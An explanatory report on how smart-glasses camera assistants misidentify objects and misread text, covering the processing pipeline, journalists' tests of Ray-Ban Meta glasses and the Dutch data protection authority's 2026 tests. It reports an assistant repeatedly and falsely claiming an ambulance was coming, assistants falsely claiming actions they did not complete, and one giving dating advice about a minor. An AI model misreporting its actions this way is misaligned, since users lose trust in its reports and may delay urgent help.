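# Misidentified objects and overconfident answers in smart glasses and other camera assistants

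## How a camera assistant turns a question into an answer

A camera assistant is an AI assistant on glasses, a phone or another device that answers questions about what the device's camera captures. With smart glasses, the wearer looks at something, asks about it aloud and hears a reply a few seconds later from small speakers in the frame. People use these assistants to identify plants and landmarks and to read labels and menus. People with little or no sight also use them to find out what is in front of them.

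Camera assistants sometimes misidentify what is in view, giving the wrong name for an object, product, species or place, or misreading text. A confident error is a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. Misidentifications of this kind are a problem for people who rely on the device, because they hear a plain, fluent sentence and have no cue to check it. A wrong name can enter at nearly every stage between the question and the reply.

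### The glasses on sale in December 2026

Meta sells most smart glasses. Its Ray-Ban glasses, made with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, have had a 12-megapixel camera since 2023 and have answered questions about pictures since an update in April 2024. Oakley models for sport followed in 2025, as did the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the right lens. The two companies showed more models on 23 September 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026). Meta also has a cheaper line under its own name.

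Google's glasses go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December, with only the Gentle Monster frames available in Korea, according to ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026). Pre-orders opened on 12 November (Izadi, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, 2026). Samsung engineered the glasses, the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames, and Google's assistant, Gemini, answers the questions. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of the field by Zhang, Chen and Liu, lists Chinese products including the Xiaomi AI Glasses, the Rokid AI Glasses Style and the RayNeo X3 Pro, which adds a display close to the eye.

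Market researchers count shipments, not users. Omdia put shipments of AI glasses at 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, with Meta above 80%, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*. Counterpoint Research found that shipments rose 263% from a year earlier and that 96% of the glasses had no display, according to Tang's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Meta's share of the glasses without displays was 94%. In the much smaller group with displays, Rokid led with 41% to Meta's 37%, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). IDC counted 3.547 million units of "smart eyewear" in the second quarter alone, up only 35.3%, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). IDC's count for one quarter is nearly as large as Omdia's for half a year, presumably because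 the two firms define the category differently, so it would be a mistake to add or average their figures.

Several million people probably own camera glasses, most of them made by Meta. Shipment figures don't measure how many owners still wear the glasses or ever ask them about a picture. Growth may be slowing. Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed in the third quarter compared with earlier in the year, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Over the longer term, IDC expects yearly shipments of display-less glasses to roughly double between 2026 and 2030, according to Gao, Sui and colleagues in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026).

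### One question, step by step

Suppose a wearer stops at a windowsill with several pots on it and asks, "What is this plant?" The glasses cannot run a large model. The Meta Ray-Ban Display has 2 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Some of the work therefore has to happen on a phone or a server.

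*JOVE-ICE* (Jin, Pi and colleagues, November 2026) describes one way to divide the work between the glasses, the paired phone and the cloud. The system runs on the JOVE line of AI glasses and sends each request to whichever of the three can handle it with the fewest resources. According to the paper, most existing AI glasses use a simpler split between device and cloud, so JOVE-ICE illustrates the steps but doesn't show how Meta's or Google's systems work.

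Speech recognition comes first. A small program on the glasses detects six spoken commands, such as "volume up", and carries them out directly. The plant question matches none of them, so the glasses stream the sound to the phone over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Software on the phone finds where the speech starts and stops, turns it into text and compares the text with its own list of eleven commands, such as "set alarm". The question doesn't match any of these either, so the phone forwards the transcript to the cloud. If the software transcribes "plant" as "plan", every later step uses the wrong word.

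In the cloud, the system chooses a model by running three small classifiers in parallel on the transcript, which takes 12 to 13 milliseconds. One checks for a device command that the phone missed, another predicts whether the request needs a picture, and the third separates simple requests from those that need outside tools such as web search. The plant question should be classified as "not a command, picture needed, simple", which sends it to Qwen3.8-27B, a model that accepts images. Small talk goes to a smaller text-only agent.

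The weakness of the three classifiers is that none has an image to work from. "Why do cacti have different shapes?" contains no "this" or "here", so the system may treat it as general knowledge and never take a picture. Jin and colleagues say this kind of mistake is the main reason JOVE-ICE was less accurate than sending every request to the tool-using agent. On two sets of test questions about pictures from wearables, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 42.5% (SuperGlasses) and from 51.9% to 50.5% (WearVQA). Answers began 0.6 and 0.3 seconds sooner, and the system processed 15% and 12% less text and image data, which lowers server costs but does little for a wearer who wants the right name.

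With this split, the glasses and phone handled only 9.6% of 428 requests from everyday use by themselves. The cloud recognised another 21.7% as commands and sent them back to the phone. The remaining 69% or so, including any question about a plant, needed a model on a server.

A JOVE-ICE device with a camera takes the picture only at this point. The image is egocentric, meaning it shows the wearer's viewpoint, and is usually wide-angle and not deliberately framed. If the wearer says "this" with five pots in view and the device has no eye tracker, nothing in the picture shows which pot they meant.

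The request also includes the recent conversation, so that "And this one?" makes sense as a follow-up. JOVE-ICE starts a new session after two minutes of silence, or after one minute if the wearer has taken the glasses off. In a test on 199 turns of conversation, it missed one of 34 points where a new session should have begun, and it cut two conversations short. When a system misses such a point, details of the previous plant can appear in the answer about the next one.

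Next, software shrinks and sends the picture. Twelve megapixels is about 4,000 by 3,000 dots, or 36 megabytes before compression, which is a lot to push through a wireless link while somebody waits. Compression removes much of that, and many systems also reduce the number of dots, either before sending or just before the model processes the image. Take a plant 300 dots wide in the original. If the software scales the long side of the picture down to 336 dots, a size that some earlier models used, the plant is 25 dots wide. The leaf edge that separates two species may be gone, and so may the print on the pot's label. (Many newer models accept larger pictures, so the loss varies a good deal between products.)

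The server then encodes the image, turning it into numbers that a language model can process. A common method cuts the picture into small squares, say 14 pixels on a side, and converts each square into a long list of numbers. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 in all. The plant in the example spans just under two of them. Two species with similar leaves can end up with nearly the same numbers.

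Some systems then search an image index or the web and give the results to the model before it answers, a step called retrieval. JOVE-ICE does this only when its classifier labels a request complex, so a plant question that looks simple gets no lookup. Retrieval is slow. On WearVox, a test of voice questions for wearables, JOVE-ICE took 13.1 seconds to begin answering questions that needed a search and 4.5 seconds for questions that did not. A search can also return a clear photograph of a look-alike with a confident caption, which the model may repeat.

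The model now generates text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Each new piece depends on the picture, the question and the pieces already written, so an early mistake tends to affect the rest of the answer. If the reply begins "This is an aloe", the rest will probably be sound advice on caring for aloes, even if the plant is something else.

Finally, a speech program reads the reply aloud, or the glasses show it on the lens if they have a display. A steady, confident voice can make a doubtful answer sound certain.

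### What a vision-language model does differently from a classifier

The central model in this chain is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Older plant-identification software mostly relied on a classifier. The difference between the two explains much of how each one fails.

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, perhaps a few thousand species, and gives each one a score. In a typical format, with invented numbers, it might score the plant on the windowsill 0.62 for aloe, 0.30 for haworthia (a small succulent that resembles an aloe) and 0.08 for everything else. An app can show the top three names with their scores, or show nothing if the best score is below 0.8. The result can still be badly wrong, because if the plant is plastic or not on the list, the scores typically still add up to one and some species still gets the highest score.

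A VLM builds its answer from a vocabulary of word pieces, computing at every step a probability for each piece that could come next. It doesn't choose from a list of species, so it can answer "What is this plant?", "Is it safe for cats?" and "What does the label say?" by the same process, and it can name a plant that no programmer listed. It can also produce a plausible Latin name that belongs to no plant. The model generates "I can't tell from this picture" piece by piece too, so it may or may not give that answer.

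A VLM also produces probabilities, but they are harder to use. If the model gives "aloe" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and then gives "vera" 0.9, the probability of that wording is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The model could also identify the same plant by saying "It looks like an aloe" or "That's a succulent, probably aloe vera", so no single number measures its confidence in the species. An ordinary spoken reply doesn't include any of these probabilities.

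JOVE-ICE uses both kinds of model. The program that predicts whether a request needs a picture is a classifier with two labels and an adjustable threshold. Its developers could lower that threshold so that the camera takes pictures more often, though this would use some extra time and bandwidth. The model that names the plant has no equally simple setting to adjust.

### Four failures under one word

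People often call any false statement from an AI model a "hallucination." For camera assistants, the word covers at least four failures, and each takes different evidence to establish.

The assistant may name the wrong object, as when it calls a haworthia an aloe. Proving that error takes someone who knows the plant, or a reliable record of what it is. It may misread text, such as reading "Haworthia" on a label as "Hawthorn", which a legible copy of the label can settle. It may describe something absent, such as a red flower on a plant that has none, which anyone can check in the picture without knowing botany. Finally, it may falsely claim to have done something, such as adding an item to a shopping list that is in fact unchanged. The evidence for that error is in the phone, since the picture doesn't show what the assistant did.

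Real cases can fit more than one category. A misread label can produce a wrong plant name, and a system can describe "this plant" without ever having taken a picture. False claims of action need particular care, because a failed action and a false report of success are separate events. On the WearVox questions that required a tool, JOVE-ICE with its Qwen models scored 20% in November 2026, and the simpler set-up it replaced scored 2%. Failed actions are evidently common in such systems, but these scores do not measure how often the assistant went on to report success.

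From here on, this report mainly covers wrong names and misread text. Both are misidentifications, in which the object or text is in front of the camera but the answer gets it wrong.

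## Documented errors and what they can show

Much of the public record of misidentification by smart glasses comes from journalists who wore a pair for a few weeks and wrote about what went wrong. The journalists' tests described here all used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and most of the detail dates from 2024, when asking about pictures was a new feature. In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published tests of six products. Its findings are far more recent and concern more serious situations, but only some involve a wrong name or misread text. None of these tests covers Google's glasses, which are not yet on sale.

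### Journalists' tests of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses

The earliest test, Engadget's *The Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses’ new AI powers are impressive, and worrying*, appeared in January 2024, while the picture feature was still in early access. The visual answers were mostly adequate. The glasses could name some plants and various other objects, and translate a street sign. The reviewer had to stand fairly close to any text because of the wide-angle lens, and the assistant tended to summarize longer passages instead of translating them.

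The errors that worried the reviewer did not involve the camera. Over several days the reviewer asked more than a dozen times who was Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the assistant never got it right. Mike Johnson had held the post since October 2023, but the assistant often named Nancy Pelosi and sometimes Kevin McCarthy, both former Speakers. It also reported that Donald Trump and Joe Biden had won the New Hampshire primaries when only six votes were in, citing two news articles that did not support the claim. It only sometimes added advice to double-check the information. These errors of fact don't belong in a count of misidentifications, but because the reviewer repeated the question so often, this is one of the better-documented cases in the press.

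The best-known test came two months later. In *Meta’s smart glasses are becoming AI. We took them for a spin*, Chen and Isaac (2024) described a month of using the glasses around San Francisco for The New York Times. Meta had given them early access too. The assistant correctly identified Chen's corgi and Isaac's Bernese mountain dog, so Chen took the glasses to Oakland Zoo and spent two hours looking at about a dozen kinds of animal. The assistant's answers there were wrong "the vast majority of the time". It called a primate a giraffe, a duck a turtle and a meerkat a giant panda, but it recognised the zebras and a blue-and-gold macaw. Chen attributed the errors partly to distance and the cages.

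Distance can't explain why the assistant misidentified a cherimoya, a green, scaly fruit that Chen had bought. Over several attempts, the assistant called it a chocolate-covered pecan, a stone fruit, an apple and finally a durian.

In a supermarket, Isaac asked the assistant whether a pack of unusual Oreos was gluten-free. The article does not make clear whether the answer was correct. Its introduction lists "determining that a pack of cookies was gluten-free" among the useful things the assistant did, but Isaac's account says the cookies were not gluten-free. Either the assistant was wrong and the introduction counted an error as a success, or the assistant was right and the introduction misreported its answer. The difference matters to a reader with coeliac disease, and the assistant's exact words would have settled it. Isaac adds that the assistant answered questions of this kind correctly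 about half the time, but does not say how many questions there were.

The assistant did better with landmarks. When Isaac looked down a street at a large dome, it correctly answered "city hall". On the drive home to Oakland, it told him he was on the Golden Gate Bridge. When he asked again, it correctly said the Bay Bridge. Isaac wondered whether the second picture showed the white towers more clearly.

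At San Francisco's Museum of Modern Art, Chen asked the assistant about roughly two dozen paintings. It described the images and materials but "couldn't identify the artist or title". It is unclear from the article whether the assistant declined to answer or gave wrong names. The difference matters because declining would have been good behaviour if a painting was obscure.

Gizmodo published *The Meta Ray-Ban Glasses Have Serious Dad-Brain* about a week after Meta's Connect conference of September 2024. The reviewer walked around an apartment full of games, figures and comic-book prints and asked the assistant about them. It mistook a print from the video game *Disco Elysium* for one from *Borderlands*, and two pictures of Samus Aran, the armoured heroine of the *Metroid* games, for Iron Man. It also mistook Marv, from the *Sin City* comics, for the Hulk, and a figure from the comic *Saga*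 for Dr. Strange. It correctly identified Luigi, who is much more famous.

The assistant also misidentified two more ordinary things. It identified a PlayStation 5 on a shelf as a PlayStation 4, "with all certainty" in the reviewer's words, and a bottle of pomegranate molasses as soy sauce. In another case, it correctly read the titles of two rulebooks for role-playing games, *Deathmatch Island* and *Lacuna*, but then suggested that they had something to do with Warhammer, an unrelated series of war games. A test that checks only whether the assistant can read a cover would miss this error.

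Another reviewer at the same outlet had used both generations of the glasses for a couple of years. According to Gizmodo's *AI In Smart Glasses Is Missing the Point*, the assistant identified every shell the reviewer picked up on a beach as a shark's tooth. The article doesn't specify the generation of the glasses, the number of shells or the assistant's exact words.

In several of these cases, the assistant named something more famous or more common than the correct answer: the Golden Gate Bridge for the Bay Bridge, a giant panda for a meerkat, soy sauce for pomegranate molasses, and Iron Man for Samus Aran. The pattern is worth testing, but a handful of cases chosen because they were funny can't confirm it, and the shark's teeth case doesn't fit it.

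### The Dutch authority's tests

In September and October 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which supervises privacy and AI in the Netherlands, tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale there, according to the anoni.net community's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). The AP's own report, *AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* ("AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass"), is dated 18 November. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reproduces most of the press release issued the next day.

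All six pairs went through privacy and security checks, but the authority extensively tested only two in simulated situations where someone's safety was at stake. The published failures of the assistants, five of which the press release describes, come mostly from these simulations.

The most serious error occurred in a staged resuscitation. A tester asked one pair of glasses how to resuscitate somebody, and the assistant said several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called one. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) pointed out that a wearer who believed this might see no need to call the emergency number, and the authority warned that the delay could be fatal.

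The glasses also misread medicine leaflets and misinterpreted extreme weather warnings. In another test, they ignored safety warnings on toys for young children. One pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. According to Hart van Nederland, the tester had shown the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl. When he stressed that the age gap was rather large, the assistant advised him to ask her age, and the testers ended the test.

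Of these five failures, the leaflet errors are the clearest misidentifications, but some doubt remains. An assistant can read a leaflet correctly and then leave a crucial interaction out of its summary, and the press release doesn't distinguish misreadings from omissions.

The weather and toy failures are harder to classify. The word "interpreting" suggests that the assistant may have read the weather warning correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. In the Dutch wording, the toy warnings were not followed, which would be a failure to act on text, not to read it. KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* relays The Register's slightly different version, in which some glasses did not process the warnings properly. That could include misreading them. Citing the toy case as evidence of misread labels goes further than the authority did.

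The ambulance claim is a false statement about an action, the last of the four failures described earlier. A sharper camera or a better image model would not obviously have prevented it, because the error did not concern the picture. The dating advice was a failure to protect a child. The tester had said outright that he was interested in a minor, so the request was unacceptable whatever the picture contained, though one could argue that the assistant should also have recognised a child in it.

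The authority's tests therefore offer less evidence about misidentification than the headlines suggest. The other failures are no less important, and an ambulance that isn't coming is a more serious problem than misnamed shells. The press release doesn't say how many leaflets the testers used, how small the print was, how far away they held it or what the assistant got wrong.

The authority also withheld the names of the products. Hart van Nederland reports that it did so because the six were only a sample, and according to KBY Technologies the authority wanted to illustrate the risks of AI glasses in general. Prices ranged from under €100 to over €500, but a spokesperson declined to link any result to a price. It is therefore unclear whether the ambulance claim came from a cheap pair running an old model or from one of the market leaders. InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не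 купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, lists Meta, RayNeo, Rokid and HTC among the brands on the Dutch market, but this does not show that their products failed.

The authority therefore advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that trust in the glasses it had examined could not currently be justified. The authority recommended that owners and managers of premises ban the glasses in their house rules. It also asked manufacturers to make their AI systems reliable enough for the purpose, above all where advice can affect health or safety. It acknowledged that the glasses have legitimate uses for people with poor sight or difficulty reading, and said that reliability is particularly important for these users. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom objected in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's,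 gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) that the regulator was leaving the glasses on sale despite the risks.

Much of the case for the advice rests on privacy and security rather than wrong answers. Anoni.net reports that the recording light was hard to notice on most of the glasses, and that all but one pair kept recording after the testers covered it. Several pairs had a flaw that let a stranger nearby take control of them. A buyer who cares only about whether the assistant names things correctly should therefore treat the advice as a reason for caution, not as a measurement of accuracy.

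### The cases side by side

The table groups the cases by type of object, with the misidentifications first. The possible harms are judgements about what such an error could lead to in ordinary use. None of the sources reports an injury.

| Type of object | What was there, and the answer | Source | Viewing conditions | Expression of doubt | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Primate: giraffe. Duck: turtle. Meerkat: giant panda | Chen and Isaac | Outdoors; many animals distant and in cages | Not reported | Slight at a zoo; serious with a venomous animal |
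| Fruit | Cherimoya: pecan, stone fruit, apple, durian | Chen and Isaac | Bought by the tester; distance not given | Not reported; the answer changed each time | Slight in a shop; serious with wild fruit |
| Food product | Pomegranate molasses: soy sauce | Gizmodo | Bottle in a kitchen cupboard | Not reported | Spoiled dish; allergic reaction if the error runs the other way |
| Food label | Gluten content of cookies: answer unclear | Chen and Isaac | Pack in the hand, in a shop | Not reported | Illness in a person with coeliac disease |
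| Bridge | Bay Bridge: Golden Gate Bridge, then correct | Chen and Isaac | Through a car window, moving | Not reported | Confusion about the route |
| Electronics | PlayStation 5: PlayStation 4 | Gizmodo | On a shelf, indoors | None, in the reviewer's judgement | Purchase of the wrong game or part |
| Fictional characters | Samus Aran: Iron Man. Marv: the Hulk | Gizmodo | Prints and figures, indoors | Unclear from the reviewer's paraphrase | Negligible |
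| Shells | Every shell: a shark's tooth | Gizmodo, later piece | Picked up on a beach | Not reported | Negligible |
| Medicine leaflet | Unspecified reading errors | Leudal.nieuws.nl | Simulated situation; details not given | Not reported for this case | Wrong dose or missed interaction |
| Weather warning (perhaps not a misidentification) | Wrong interpretation | Leudal.nieuws.nl | Details not given | Not reported for this case | Exposure to a storm or flood |
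| Toy warning (perhaps not a misidentification) | Warning not followed | Leudal.nieuws.nl | Details not given | Not reported for this case | Choking or other injury to a child |
| Emergency (not a misidentification) | No ambulance called: ambulance on its way | Leudal.nieuws.nl | Staged resuscitation | Not reported; claim repeated several times | Death through delayed help |
| Request about a minor (not a misidentification) | Dating advice given | Hart van Nederland | AI-generated picture shown to the glasses | Not applicable | Abuse of a child |
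| Public facts (not a misidentification) | Mike Johnson was Speaker: Pelosi or McCarthy | Engadget | No picture needed | Advice to double-check, some of the time | Misinformed voters |

The column on doubt is the weakest because almost no one recorded whether a wrong answer came with a warning, which wearers need to know. The journalists mostly paraphrased the answers. "It mistook a duck for a turtle" could describe either "That's a turtle" or "It's hard to see, but it may be a turtle", and only the first is a confident error. The authority said in general terms that the glasses can sound convincing when they are wrong. This is probably fair, but the press release doesn't quote the answers behind this claim.

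The column on viewing conditions is more informative. Poor conditions may explain the errors involving the zoo and the bridge. They are a weaker explanation for the errors involving shells the wearer had picked up or a console on a shelf at home, so moving closer cannot prevent every error.

### Why the cases give no error rate

A single well-documented error proves that the assistant can make it. One misread leaflet, for example, is enough to refute a claim that the assistant never misreads them. Developers can also learn from an error about a failure that nobody had thought to test for, such as the phantom ambulance. But a buyer can't use a list of errors, however long, to work out how often to expect one.

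These tests produced more errors than everyday use would, partly because of the objects and situations chosen. Chen looked for the most exotic fruit in the shop. The first Gizmodo reviewer chose objects from "my regular, ultra-nerdy hobbies". The Dutch testers picked situations in which a wrong answer could hurt someone, as a safety regulator should, but such situations make up a small part of anyone's day.

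Everyday use is hard to define, though. The second Gizmodo reviewer often struggled to think of anything to ask, and ended up looking at a scooter and being told what it was. If half of a wearer's questions are that easy, the overall error rate will be low, and nearly meaningless because the wearer already knew those answers. The shells were one of the few things the reviewer had a real reason to ask about.

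The errors reported in these articles also don't show how often an assistant is wrong. Suppose two reviewers each ask 300 questions. One has an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time and gets six wrong answers. The other has an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time and gets 60. If each article has room for only the six funniest errors, the two articles will read much the same, even though one assistant is wrong ten times as often. Chen and Isaac and Gizmodo also report successes, but without the total number of questions, a reader can't calculate an error rate.

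We can learn little even from the zoo visit, which comes closest to a proper sample. If 10 of 12 answers were wrong (the article gives no exact figure), the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying error rate would run from about 55% to 95%. That interval would apply only to caged animals at Oakland Zoo, seen through one version of the software in early 2024, and not to other objects such as soup tins.

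Testers also can't report errors they don't notice. Chen knew that the fruit was a cherimoya because he had bought it, and the Gizmodo reviewer owned the figures. But people usually ask about things they don't recognise, so a wrong answer sounds as plausible to them as a right one. Published cases therefore overrepresent objects that the tester already knew, and complaints from ordinary users probably undercount the errors that matter most.

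Meta can update the model on its servers without changing anything the wearer can see. While Engadget's reviewer was waiting for Meta to explain the wrong answers about the Speaker, the answers changed slightly but were still wrong. An outsider can't tell whether Meta was repairing the model or the answers were just varying as usual.

The museum paintings also show how easily a tester can misjudge the effect of an update. A Meta spokesman told Chen that an update released after his visit had improved art recognition. Chen tried again and the assistant succeeded, but he showed it more famous works, including the Mona Lisa, on a computer screen. The software, the fame of the pictures and the viewing conditions had all changed, and the assistant might have recognised the Mona Lisa even before the update.

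For the same reason, the cases from 2024 are poor evidence about glasses bought today. The Dutch tests of autumn 2026 show that at least some products now in shops make reading errors and false claims, but they can't show whether the Ray-Ban Meta glasses still confuse ducks with turtles.

An error is more informative when the same question has been asked repeatedly. Engadget's reviewer asked about the Speaker more than twelve times and never got the right answer. If the assistant had an even chance of being right each time, a series of twelve questions would produce only wrong answers about once in 4,000 tries. So the reviewer had found a stable fault, at least for those few days. The ambulance claim also recurred, which makes a fluke less likely. By contrast, the bridge question got one wrong answer and one right one. Each of these findings is about a single question and shouldn't be extended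 to the assistant as a whole.

Who supplied the device also matters, though less than the factors above. Meta gave The New York Times early access and gave Gizmodo a pair of glasses. Consumer Reports bought its pair at retail for a blind reviewer, but said the result was not a formal product evaluation.

### Recording an error so that others can check it

Most of the gaps in the table would have taken a minute or two to fill at the time. Meta's *Sun’s Out, Fun’s Out! Tips & Tricks for Traveling With Your Ray-Ban* presents never having to take out a phone as an advantage. That is convenient on a walk, but a wearer who never takes out the phone has only memory to rely on afterwards. Chen and Isaac rightly took screenshots of the transcripts that Meta's software made.

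The first thing to save is the picture the glasses took for the question, if the product allows it, because a second photograph may be sharper or have a different object in the middle. Even the saved file may differ from what the model received, since the system may have shrunk the picture on the way, so it also helps to note the distance, the light and whether the wearer was moving. Bystanders should be kept out of the frame, as the Dutch authority warns that filming them is almost always illegal in the Netherlands.

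The next step is to copy the question and the answer word for word, including any "probably" or "it looks like". The transcript of the question shows whether speech recognition changed a word. The entry should end before the user disputes the answer. When Engadget's reviewer objected that Pelosi was no longer Speaker, the assistant agreed at once and named McCarthy, which was also wrong. A revised answer is evidence of how the assistant responds to pressure, so it belongs in a separate entry.

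The record also needs proof of what the object was. For a packaged product, this can be a close photograph of the label. For a plant or an animal, it may have to come from a specialist or a sign at the enclosure. Another app's identification is not enough, because that app may make the same mistake.

A tester can note the model of the glasses, the version of their firmware (the software built into them), the version of the phone app, the country, and the date and time, but the name of the AI model is often unavailable. The Dutch authority found that users don't get enough information about which models process their data. The assistant's own answer can't be relied on for this. In the first Gizmodo test, it answered that it was using Llama 3.1 70B, but that model, as Meta released it, accepts only text, so something else must have been handling the pictures. The date and time are the best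 substitute for the model's name because the manufacturer can match them to its own logs.

Finally, asking the question ten times is enough to separate a stable fault from an occasional one. Each attempt should use a new picture and a new conversation, since an assistant that still has "soy sauce" in the conversation may repeat it. The count should include correct answers and abstentions as well as errors. Trying the same object from closer up, and an easier object of the same kind, is also useful in a separate set of attempts.

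A complete record for the bottle in the cupboard might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object and proof | Pomegranate molasses, 250 ml; close photograph of front and back labels |
| Picture | Original file from the glasses, not cropped |
| Conditions | Kitchen cupboard, ceiling light on, about 60 cm away, label facing forwards |
| Exact question | "What's in this bottle?" |
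| Exact answer | "This is a bottle of soy sauce." |
| Expression of doubt | None |
| Device and software | Model of glasses, firmware version, app version, country |
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 18:42, Central European Time |
| Repeats, same conditions | 10 attempts in new conversations: 7 soy sauce, 1 balsamic vinegar, 1 correct, 1 abstention |
| Repeats at 25 cm | 10 attempts in new conversations: 9 correct, 1 soy sauce |

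Another owner can check this record by buying the same bottle, and the manufacturer can check it by looking up the request. The second set of repeats also makes the record relevant to other products, because it suggests that the assistant failed because of the small print rather than a lack of knowledge about the product. If the same tester repeats both sets after the next update, with the same bottle on the same shelf, any large change will be much easier to interpret than Chen's second look at the paintings.

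## Why models name the wrong thing

In the invented record of the molasses bottle, moving closer corrected most of the wrong answers. It would have helped little with the seashells, because the reviewer had already picked them up. A better camera would fix only the first error, although both sound the same to the wearer.

Research points to five causes. The picture may contain too little detail, the image encoder may give similar codes to different things, or the model may have been trained on few examples of the category. The model may also rely on what it expects to see over what the picture shows, or answer about the wrong object. An error can have more than one of these causes. Most of the experiments tested models on prepared pictures, not finished glasses, so they explain how errors arise better than how often wearers will encounter them.

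### Too little detail reaches the model

A wide-angle camera spreads its pixels over a large part of the scene, which leaves few for any one object. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses take 3,024 by 4,032 pixel pictures, according to Android Central's *If you don't love the Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) glasses*. UploadVR's *Oakley Meta Vanguard Now Shipping & Available In Stores* (2025) gives the Ray-Ban Meta's field of view as 100 degrees.

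These two figures allow a rough estimate of how large an object appears in the image. Suppose the 100 degrees run from corner to corner and the lens doesn't distort. Half the diagonal is 2,520 pixels and spans 50 degrees, so the focal length is 2,520 ÷ tan 50°, or about 2,115 pixels. An object's width in pixels is 2,115 × its real width ÷ its distance. A food tin 7.5 cm wide on a shelf 3 metres away is therefore 2,115 × 0.075 ÷ 3 ≈ 53 pixels wide, and letters 1 cm tall on its label are about 7 pixels tall. (If the 100 degrees run along the long side instead, all these figures fall by a fifth.) Meta advertises a 122-degree, 12-megapixel camera on the Oakley Meta Vanguard. On the same assumptions, the tin would be only about 35 pixels wide in that camera's image.

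The system may then shrink the picture. Apps from other companies can receive live video from Meta's glasses at three sizes, from 360 by 640 to 720 by 1,280 pixels, according to Meta's *StreamingResolution Enum*. UploadVR links the upper limit to Bluetooth and says the glasses automatically lower the resolution when bandwidth is short. Meta's own assistant may well work from larger pictures. The table gives sizes in pixels and assumes that the video keeps the full height of the picture and loses only the sides.

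| Picture size | Tin at 3 m | 1 cm letters at 3 m | Tin at 50 cm | 1 cm letters at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,024 × 4,032 | 53 | 7 | 317 | 42 |
| 1,536 × 2,048 | 27 | 4 | 161 | 21 |
| 720 × 1,280 | 17 | 2 | 101 | 13 |
| 360 × 640 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 7 |

Nobody can read a letter 2 pixels tall, but 17 pixels may be enough to show that the object is a tin. A model given such an image can get the kind of object right but guess the brand.

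In *GLIMPSE*, Ramachandran, Arun and colleagues (2026) at Meta's wearables laboratory measured how image resolution affects text recognition. Their software recognised 89.04% of words at 12 megapixels, 56.44% at 5 and 19.80% at 3. Going from 12 to 3 megapixels only halves the height and width of each letter, so many of the words must have been only just legible at 12.

Answers were also less accurate at lower resolution. On 208 questions about text in 112 videos, a system that streamed 12-megapixel video to a server answered 74% correctly, and one that streamed 3-megapixel video answered 41%. The second system also sent 2 frames a second instead of 30, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. GLIMPSE reads the text on the device at full resolution and sends only small video frames to the server. It answered 72% correctly using 49% of the power, which suggests that engineers can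 largely solve this problem for printed text. The paper assumes that coarse pictures are good enough for recognising objects, but it includes no tests of this on lookalike species or products.

Detail also depends on the camera and the viewing angle. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) compared cameras by running text-recognition software on pictures of signs taken while walking. Average accuracy was 0.144 for Meta glasses, 0.183 for an iPhone 15 Pro Max's ultra-wide camera and 0.494 for its main camera. Walking speed made little difference to the glasses (0.169 when slow, 0.123 when very fast). Viewing angle mattered much more. The glasses reached 43% of the main camera's accuracy when facing the sign, but only 11% at 30 degrees to the side. Accuracy was also lower on poor pictures in WearVQA, the wearable test mentioned earlier.

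A tester can check whether low resolution caused an error by shrinking the saved picture to the size the model probably received. If a person can't identify the object in the smaller picture either, the model had little detail to work with. Low-resolution errors also tend to disappear at close range, and they affect the small print on a package but not the large print.

### The encoder gives similar codes to different things

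Many VLMs turn pictures into numerical codes with an encoder from the CLIP family, which learned by matching pictures with captions. The caption "a dog on a lawn" fits whether the dog faces left or right, so this training does little to make the codes for those two pictures differ.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced a way to search for such gaps. The researchers ran large image collections through CLIP and through DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They kept pairs whose CLIP codes were nearly the same (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the codes point in the same direction) but whose DINOv2 codes were clearly different (below 0.6). They then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as which way a dog is facing.

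A model earned a point only if it answered the question correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that. People answered 95.7% of individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were random. Larger encoders improved on only two of nine kinds of detail, colour and an object's condition. Text, counting and direction remained difficult.

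Two models that use CLIP as their image encoder tended to struggle with the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP itself, with a correlation above 0.7. This is good evidence that the errors began in the encoder, though it covers only nine kinds of detail. The scores can't be used to estimate everyday error rates, because the researchers chose pictures that CLIP had failed on.

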